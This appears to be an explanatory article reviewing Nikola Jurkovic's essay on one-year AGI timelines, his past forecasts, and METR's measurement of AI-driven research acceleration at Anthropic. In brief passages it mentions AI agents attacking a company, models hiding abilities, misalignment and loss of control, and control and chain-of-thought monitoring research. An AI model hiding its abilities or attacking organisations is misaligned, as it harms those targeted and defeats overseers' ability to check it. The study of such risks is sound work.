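# Nikola Jurkovic's essay on orienting to one-year AGI timelines

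## What the essay says and the terms it uses

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* is an essay by Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He posted it on 13 November 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about the dangers of advanced AI takes place. Jurkovic thinks AI far more capable than any human may arrive by about early 2028 unless somebody slows its development. He uses this forecast to advise people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. He thinks most of those in nontechnical jobs are doing work that will produce results too late, and that they should probably try instead to bring about a halt or a steep slowdown in AI development within 6 to 12 months.

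Eight days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, had published a report on the speed of AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Jurkovic treats the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, even after allowing for doubts about the report and about how quickly AI progress would lead to further progress.

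Early on, the essay had a score of 81 from readers' votes and had drawn 8 comments. Others also had short timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had written in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that they all now expected AI able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) collected this and other revised forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and noted that there were also many sceptics. On 20 November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people in AI safety had given up hope of a solution through policy. Jurkovic had not given up on policy, and two of his three proposals for nontechnical people call on governments to act.

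### The author

In March 2026 METR's website listed Jurkovic as a member of its technical staff. He worked there on running evaluations, threat modelling (working out how AI systems could come to do serious harm) and forecasting, and he held a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society. He was not among the technical staff named on the website in late November, so he may have left before he wrote the essay, though that list may have been incomplete. His connection to METR matters because he says its report was the main reason he shortened his forecast.

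Before writing the essay, Jurkovic had worked with Eli Lifland and the forecasting company FutureSearch in April 2025 to estimate when AI would overtake the best human engineers at the coding involved in AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch reported in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that Jurkovic's central estimate was 2028, Lifland's 2030 and FutureSearch's 2033.

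Jurkovic calls the 2026 essay a sequel to his *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024). The earlier essay grew out of small workshops he had led on planning for the early arrival of powerful AI. He had also taken part in several wargames on the subject.

### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. Jurkovic defined it in 2024 as AI that can do 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. Remote labour is work that a person can do from anywhere through a computer, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical work. The 2022 date ties the standard to the job market before chatbots had changed it much. He did not think the exact wording mattered much because, he wrote, once AI can take over AI research, it will soon meet practically any definition of AGI, barring a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe.

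*Superintelligence*, also called ASI, means AI far better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. If a system could replace nearly all the accountants, programmers and copy editors of 2022, but the best physicists and negotiators could still outperform it, it would count as AGI but not as superintelligence.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Forecasters usually state it as a median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. Someone whose median is early 2028 therefore sees a 50% chance that it will happen later, possibly much later. The median can also differ from the most likely date, because the probability may peak in one year while a long tail of later years holds more than half of it. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely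 year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later.

*Automation of AI research* means AI systems doing the work of designing, building and testing new AI systems. Forecasters have tried to define degrees of it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The "superhuman AI researcher" described by Lifland and colleagues is much more capable. A company that had one would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and keep a team of the world's best human researchers.

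*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, which Jurkovic co-wrote, defines a "superhuman coder" numerically. A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not devising or prioritizing them, although Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to be at least as good at those two tasks as a typical researcher at a leading company.

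Jurkovic predicts that AI will "dramatically automate and accelerate" AI research in 2027. Automation means that AI does more of the work, and acceleration means that the results improve faster. AI could write nearly all of a company's code but speed up progress only a little if, for example, experiments still had to wait for scarce computing power.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, which speeds it up further. By this definition, RSI begins as soon as AI gives its makers any real help. Some writers use the phrase more strictly, for a threshold. Hashim and colleagues define it as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own, which they thought companies were close to in November 2026 but had not reached. Jurkovic's usage is slightly inconsistent. In the essay he quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on the current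 level of speedup from RSI, which implies that RSI has begun. But in comments on LessWrong he has also put the chance that companies will "kick off the RSI loop" within three years above 50%, which suggests that it has not.

If the loop runs fast enough, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, very rapid growth in AI capability. Jurkovic worries that the leading company could go through one without having solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

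A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable frontier models, the most advanced models of their day. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing that development without halting it. Employees of frontier AI companies had used the word in a public statement earlier in 2026. The statement had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered the choice of word one of the statement's key moves because it distinguished pacing from a pause, a slowdown or a shutdown. He also gave the drafters credit for asking only for groundwork that would make a later intervention possible.

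Beyond groundwork, Jurkovic wants either a pause or "aggressive pacing" (his term for a large slowdown) within a year. He does not quantify "aggressive" in his summary. He also sees no sharp line between acting and not acting. In his comments, he describes pausing and pacing as a "hazy set of actions" that companies can practise on a small scale first, and most of which get easier with precedent. He contrasts this with the idea of a pause as something the world can do only once and must save for a dangerously late moment.

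### The argument

Jurkovic does not number his claims, but his summary breaks down into five steps.

1. If nobody slows AI development, AI will probably automate and accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027, and the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028.
2. In a substantial share of the futures in which the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe takes a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months.
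3. Most nontechnical people in AI safety are not doing work that is likely to pay off in that time.
4. They should probably switch to persuading the AI companies, to lobbying in California or, if a sufficiently serious incident happens, to lobbying the federal government.
5. Technical people outside the companies should lay the groundwork for a pause and gather evidence of risk, with help from technical people inside. Some researchers should meanwhile keep working on alignment.

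In the second step, Jurkovic makes a claim about a substantial share of the futures in which the leading company has failed at alignment. He does not predict catastrophe. His recommendations, which he introduces with the words "If this is true", depend on the first two steps.

The third step depends on what people in the field call a *theory of change*, an account of how a piece of work is supposed to achieve its aim. Jurkovic applies a deadline to these accounts. A programme that prepares graduates for government jobs in 2029 might be excellent by ordinary standards and still fail his test, because on his forecast the decisive period would be over before they started work.

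Jurkovic's three options for nontechnical people differ in whom they try to persuade. "Lab advocacy" aims to get labs, meaning companies that build frontier AI, to slow down or pause without any government involvement. Lobbying in California aims for a state law or an executive order that would impose the slowdown. Jurkovic recommends federal lobbying, directed at Congress or the Trump administration, if something roughly ten times as severe as "the Hugging Face incident" happens within six months. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and Jurkovic has described that kind of incident as one in which a real company loses days of work defending itself against an AI agent or a swarm of them. He calls the three options by far the most promising for nontechnical people and thinks the same plausibly holds for many technical people.

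Jurkovic suggests two lines of work for technical people at outside organisations. The first is to lay the groundwork for a pause by measuring how fast AI is progressing, how far AI has taken over AI research, and how companies divide their computing power among different uses. The second is to gather evidence of risk through *embedded assessments*, in which outside investigators work within a company and look into incidents, signs of misalignment or loss of control, and abilities that a model hides. Both depend on cooperation from inside the companies, so he asks technical staff there to give the outsiders as much access and staff time as they need.

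In case the whole plan fails and superintelligence does arrive soon, Jurkovic also wants some people working on alignment and on *control*, the study of how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may not be trustworthy. He is thinking especially of the first AI systems that do research themselves. This work includes trying to make companies more willing to devote computing power to safety or accept limits on how they build their models. One such limit would preserve "CoT monitorability", people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the chain of thought it writes as it works.

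### How the dates fit together

Counting from the day Jurkovic posted the essay, his 6 to 12 months for action would end between mid-May and mid-November 2027. He also expects AI to transform AI research that year. On 17 November 2026 he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that put his median for AGI around the end of 2027, a little over a year away, which matches the "1 year" in the new essay's title. An earlier note there, from February 2026, had put it at the end of 2029. His tentative median for superintelligence is early 2028. The period for action would thus close shortly before his median date for AGI and a few months before the one for superintelligence.

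Jurkovic's medians for AGI and superintelligence are only months apart. That difference is only a rough guide to the gap he expects, but the gap is clearly short. His 2024 remark about definitions suggests a reason. He expects AI to take over AI research before it meets most definitions of AGI, so by then AI would already be building its successors at machine speed. The definitions themselves allow a longer gap. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives odds on a similar interval, which starts when AI can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and ends when it clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine out of ten fields. The post gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten.

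All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Jurkovic states this condition for both the superintelligence date in the essay and the AGI date in his note. The condition is common in this kind of forecasting. Lifland and colleagues apply it to their predictions for 2027, and in 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no wars, pandemics or serious supply chain disruptions.

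The condition can move a date by years, as an exchange in the comments on the 2024 essay shows. Jurkovic's median date for AGI was then the end of 2027, about the same as it is now. When a reader asked for his median date for superintelligence, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it, he gave one around the middle of 2029. He said it was that late largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. If the campaign he now recommends succeeded, early 2028 could pass without superintelligence, and that would not count against his forecast.

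## The 2024 predecessor and how its forecasts fared

Jurkovic posted *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on 22 December 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3, a model with strong test results. He already expected AGI soon, so o3 did not change his forecast much, but he thought some readers might feel disoriented and want help with planning. He drew on workshops with about 50 participants, though he said the post was mostly his own thoughts. He assumed a median date of 2027 for AGI without arguing for it.

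Most of his advice followed from a year-by-year scenario. In 2025 and 2026, people still do most of the work at AI companies, while AI progresses from two-hour coding tasks to tasks that take several days. Late in 2026, the US government realizes that AI will decide national power and places the companies under oversight that borders on nationalization. Development continues at a similar pace because other nuclear-armed states are racing too. From 2027, AI agents do most of the work, and company leaders mainly decide how to divide millions of them among research areas. AGI arrives by the end of 2027. By the end of 2028, humans can no longer contribute to the technical side of the research.

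### The predictions against the record

Jurkovic predicted a score of about 85% for the end of June 2025 on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. The usual version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from Python projects and checks each fix with automatic tests. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) put the best score at 70% in early May 2025. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4, which scored 72.5% (InfoQ, *Anthropic Introduces Claude 4 Family and Claude Code*, 2025). *AI 2027* had also forecast 85% by the middle of the year, but its own team's review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), found no score above 74.5%. Jurkovic's forecast was therefore more than ten points too high. The record was still below 85% at the end of December, at 80.9% (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI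 progress*).

A later score above 85% on SWE-bench Verified would be weak evidence of when AI reached the ability he had in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different test because this one is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data may include the problems or their solutions.

His second forecast for June 2025 was that AI would score about 1.1 on RE-Bench, at no greater cost than paying a human. METR built this test from seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. Among METR's human experts, who had eight hours per problem, the median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. By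 May 2025 a model had just passed the median human, as Binksmith and colleagues noted, but it was still well short of 1.1. Epoch AI's figure for the end of the year is 1.13, which Gemini 3 Pro scored on five of the seven problems. If that smaller set is accepted, the prediction came true at most about six months late.

Jurkovic warned in 2024 that even if all of these predictions were correct, they would not be strong evidence for his timeline, because benchmark results are so loosely connected to real-world effects. By the same reasoning, the predictions he got wrong are not strong evidence against it.

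He also expected AI assistants to do most two-hour software engineering tasks competently by the end of 2025. This is harder to score. The nearest measure is the "50% time horizon" that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), a METR team that included Jurkovic, proposed. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the turn of the year, about five hours according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, so it should have completed well over half of the two-hour tasks in METR's collection. But Jurkovic's forecast was about real-world tasks, and about assistants that could change several files at once with no errors most of the time. A METR trial had found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed open-source developers down. The tools improved a great deal during the year, so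 the forecast was probably right, though nobody seems to have tested it as he stated it.

His prediction that agents would competently do multi-day coding tasks by the end of 2026 looks right. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, or one and a half working days. Cotra did not take this figure literally, because the test had too few long tasks to measure such a model well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate held, the horizon would have passed 50 hours by December, which is more than a working week. But these horizons are based on a 50% success rate, which is a low bar for competence.

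For the same date, Jurkovic imagined employees who were "thoroughly freaked out" and expected AGI within two years. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The statement shows that many employees were worried enough to sign something in public, but not how soon they expected AGI.

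The prediction of near-nationalization in late 2026 was wrong, barring an upheaval in the last weeks of December. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Hashim and colleagues were still describing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies as proposals. No law required a frontier model to meet a safety standard before release, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), and a Justice Department task force was targeting California's AI laws. So far, events have supported a reader of the 2024 essay who objected that nationalization did not fit the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. Another reader had replied that governments become flexible when things get dangerous.

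Jurkovic's technical forecasts were either roughly right or months too early, but his main political forecast failed outright. One failure is weak evidence about his political judgement, but the new essay also relies on that judgement, since it recommends campaigns that have to influence companies or governments within a year.

He did better on some other questions. In a survey of 421 forecasters that ran until January 2025, he gave an 80% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI acting autonomously from low to medium during the year, a 73% chance that it would do the same for cybersecurity, and a 37% chance that it would give a high rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened, and the median respondent had given them lower chances of 65%, 60% and 30%.

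### Changes in his median

Jurkovic soon moved his median date for AGI later than the end of 2027. In an undated comment he put AGI four years away because progress in 2025 had been underwhelming, and in a note of 12 February 2026 he gave the end of 2029. In an earlier review of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he judged that his 2025 predictions had held up "pretty well". In the February note he called them a bit too bullish and said that the developments he predicted had affected AI progress and adoption less than he expected.

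His point about adoption is debatable. Epoch AI found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, almost double the survey's median forecast of $16 billion. He had better support on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project estimated that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*.

On 17 November 2026 he returned to his earlier forecast of the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Within about nine months, his estimate of the time left before AGI had fallen from almost four years to a little over one.

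One can read these changes as a forecaster responding to evidence, as he should. Jurkovic gave a reason for each change, and other people who follow the same evidence moved in the same directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found progress somewhat faster than the historical rate but no very large jumps. The AI Futures Project's timelines also lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026, and Mowshowitz described many people reconsidering theirs after the METR report. If someone's median had stayed fixed through two years of such news, we might suspect that it wasn't based on evidence.

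In his February note, Jurkovic adjusted to a slow year just as progress was speeding up. Three weeks later, Cotra wrote that her own January forecasts for 2026 already seemed much too conservative. By early April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Jurkovic then moved his forecast two years in the other direction, mainly because of one report. He does not derive his original median in the essay, so readers cannot check how far any piece of evidence should have moved it.

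Most other forecasters also expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This result makes Jurkovic's original date look less extreme than it did in February, though it does not show that the date is right.

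A more general suspicion is that AGI always seems imminent. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares talk about the threat of AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever, and suggests that people reconsider their focus on doom if little has changed by 2028. Jurkovic's record does not fit this pattern well. If he had kept AGI at a constant distance, he would now be forecasting late 2029. Instead he has returned to his original date, which is now close enough that it will soon be clear whether he was right.

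I think his revisions were responsive but noisy. His forecast date has moved by two years twice in two years and could do so again, so plans that depend on it should allow for that. The two medians may also rest on different assumptions, since he stated in November 2026 that his forecast excluded any deliberate slowdown but did not state this for his 2024 median.

### The bets he declined

Jurkovic also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader named Vasco Grilo offered to bet against him, hoping to win money to donate to animal welfare. Grilo first proposed betting that superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, would not arrive before the end of 2027. When Jurkovic answered that his median for superintelligence was around mid-2029, Grilo offered to move the date to match.

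Jurkovic declined, though he said he might change his mind. He did not know whether people would still be alive after superintelligence, whether money and property rights would still matter, or whether anyone would honour the agreement. He also thought people in AI safety should probably avoid debt, because it could put a security clearance at risk. Grilo then suggested a simpler bet without a loan. If Metaculus declared by the end of 2029 that superintelligence had arrived, Grilo would pay Jurkovic $10,000 in January 2025 dollars. Otherwise, Jurkovic would pay Grilo the same amount. Grilo was willing to move the date later to compensate for the risk that Jurkovic would win but be dead.

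His refusal of the earlier offer is weak evidence about how sincerely he held his forecast, because an even bet at one's own median has an expected value of zero. Even the later version, with six months' grace, offered him little. If he had given himself a 55% chance of winning, his expected gain would have been $1,000 (55% of $10,000 minus 45% of $10,000), before any discount for futures in which the money is useless. In February 2026, when he did not expect even AGI until the end of 2029, he would have expected to lose the bet. By November, he had revised his forecast enough that he would have expected to win, unless somebody slowed AI down.

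### How the advice changed

Jurkovic's first piece of advice in 2024 was to join one of the few places that would have leverage over what happened. His list of important players included the leaders of AI companies, safety researchers, the US government, companies trailing the leader, and bad actors. He left out "The AI Safety Community" because he thought outsiders without much financial, social or intellectual capital would have little leverage. Outside researchers were on the list, but he told them to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company would use it. One rough test was whether employees would share the work on their internal Slack.

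He also told readers to plan year by year and to skip preparatory steps where they could. For example, he suggested that someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to gain credentials consider applying to an AGI company right away. He argued that the only work that mattered was work that had to be done before AGI, since AGI could do the rest. One reader doubted this because they expected a smoother transition, with many AGIs and ordinary productivity growth, in which human work would matter for longer.

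In the 2026 essay, Jurkovic asks many of the people he had considered marginal to campaign for a pause or a steep slowdown, which is now the main goal. This is a smaller change than it looks, because a pause was already his fallback in 2024. He wanted systems for pausing, and for persuading others to pause, in case nobody could show that the AI agents were safe. He also told a commenter that policy work could absorb many more people and that advocacy was only beginning.

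The reason he gives in his summary is the shorter timeline. With three years left, a person could still get hired by a company and influence its research, but that route is much less promising with 6 to 12 months left for anyone who has not already started. A shorter deadline does not by itself give outsiders more leverage, though, and three other developments help explain why he might now think they have some.

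The government never locked down the AI companies. In 2024 Jurkovic expected a lockdown to exclude outside researchers almost completely, and he advised people to prepare for security clearances by staying out of debt and limiting foreign contacts. METR has since examined AI research at Anthropic and published what it found. Employees had also organized in public, so a campaign aimed at the companies would have allies inside them. California was considering emergency shutdowns and outside monitors, which gave lobbyists proposals to work with.

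These openings make the new advice more reasonable than it would have been in 2024, but they don't make success likely.

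## METR's measurement of faster AI research at Anthropic

Jurkovic returned to his original date because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase came from AI doing research and development (R&D). It was much more confident in its answer to the first question than in its answer to the second.

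### How METR did the work

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

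METR called its access to this data unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measurements from pretraining (when a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards a model for good results). METR also saw how much computing power went into each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

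METR did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to, but it learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that this date puts a model the public never received on the same timeline as the released ones. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and refused some, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

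METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

### From index scores to an acceleration factor

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. It statistically fits a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so that the difference between the two predicts how well the model does on that benchmark. A new model can therefore get a score even if nobody ran it on the older, easier benchmarks.

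The units are arbitrary, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as capable, but rates of increase can still be compared. The acceleration factor is the slope of a line through the scores since October 2025 divided by the slope of a line through the earlier scores. dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong, and gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. METR's factor of 1.9 implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

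dprkay notes that even a straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in METR's 50% time horizon. If the slope doubles, the horizon takes half as long to double.

The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the scores but assumes METR's preferred method is right. When METR varied how it analysed the data, it got estimates from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

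METR gives two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may fit its models to benchmarks less closely than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. The headline estimate is a judgement based partly on unpublished evidence.

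### One jump or a faster pace

One exceptional model can distort a trend measured over only a year. Anthropic released such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested the model was a one-time jump. If so, progress would have continued at the old rate from a higher level, and a line fitted across the jump would overstate the current pace.

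The public models alone are compatible with a step at Mythos and no other change. Mowshowitz grants this, though he was always sceptical of the idea. METR now considers a lasting change of slope more plausible because of the unreleased models. Those models also raised the estimate, which had been at least 1.5 in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier and about 1.7 in a later document for a Haiku model.

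The data may reflect both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterward. dprkay fitted the data this way and found that it matched quite well, with the new slope 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raised the factor to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

These alternatives rest on the same few points as METR's estimate, and the error bars are large. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less information than two separate models would. Whether the right number is 1.6 or 1.9 depends on the choice between a jump and a steeper slope, but dprkay's versions with a jump still show considerable acceleration.

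### What the benchmarks leave out

The index covers tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. A lot of research can't be graded this way, such as deciding which question is worth a month of scarce computing power or noticing that a promising result comes from a mistake. METR accepts that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and words its conclusion accordingly.

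Anthropic might also have fitted its recent models more closely to the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain, which would make scores rise faster than the models' usefulness. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR named this as one of two ways its estimate could be too high. The other was that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

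METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are getting closer to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly everything on a test and their scores no longer show which model is better. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on tests of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Jurkovic is one of the paper's eleven contributors, so he was still publishing with METR a week after he posted his essay.

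Better measurements would not necessarily lower the estimate, because saturated tests can hide progress as well as distort it. But inferring how fast AI is improving at research from its progress on tasks with an answer key requires an extra step that METR does not claim to have established.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, everything else would have raised it by only about a fifth.

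A company's models could improve faster for reasons other than AI. The company could increase the computing power used for training (training compute) more quickly than before, hire more or better researchers, or find an improved training method without much help from AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This matters because more compute has traditionally been the reason models improve. The finding covers only training compute, however, and Zinner points out that Anthropic also uses compute to run experiments and AI agents. The effect of this compute is hard to separate from AI's contribution, since agents need compute to do research.

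Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause. One interviewee thought it was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mention it. But Anthropic was also hiring during the earlier period, so the old trend already includes steady growth in staff. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if the workforce had started to grow faster or the new hires were unusually good.

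In the interviews, one researcher described experiments that nobody used to bother with because each took a day or two to program. With Mythos Preview, programming them took almost no effort. Another researcher said some very promising directions came from colleagues who could give an internal agent system ten ideas at once and see which ones worked. Anthropic also has a test in which each new model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating these numbers as gains in real training.

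Such observations are difficult to turn into a percentage. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, some employees estimated their speedup to be as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

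METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's share of the acceleration, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. The estimate applies to October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, takes this to mean that those other causes played a larger role then than they do now.

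#### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of the same compute. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace of progress. If the overall pace doubles while compute keeps growing as before, the contribution from better methods must triple, from half of the old pace to one and a half times it. Cotra puts the required increase at 2.5 to 3 times, then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

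Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. To make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests that labour may by now need to become about 10 times as productive. She means that the same people would work 10 times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because people in large teams slow each other down.

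Cotra notes that this figure is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic employees reported. The match only weakly supports the figure, because METR had little trust in the employees' answers.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI tools made them a median of 3 times as fast, though METR questioned whether even that figure was too high. If Anthropic's researchers were 3 times as fast, Cotra's assumptions would make discovery about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The tools had improved by October, so Anthropic's researchers may well have been faster than the survey respondents. But anyone who thinks AI caused most of a doubling should believe either that it made those researchers several times faster still or that research depends less on experiment compute than Cotra assumes.

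#### The explanation from reasoning models

nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024. The author added this argument after METR's report appeared. The best scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. nostalgebraist found that the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

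Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later. If coding agents had doubled the pace again, one might expect the industry as a whole to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

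This fits METR's lower figure for all developers rather well. The developers' combined trend would already have included OpenAI's faster pace before October 2025, so a later acceleration at Anthropic would add less to it. This also fits METR's view that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration.

METR's finding on training compute does not clearly rule out a shift of compute toward reinforcement learning, because a company can make that shift without its total compute growing any faster. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute but published no breakdown of the acceleration by stage of training, so outsiders cannot check how well METR excluded this possibility.

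A one-off improvement in training might still have started a faster pace that AI assistance now sustains. METR's account is roughly this, and the interviews make it believable. Judging from the public evidence, AI probably explains much of the current pace. Readers have to take the 80% figure more on trust, because Anthropic removed METR's main reasons for it.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose any removals and to state whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

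A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

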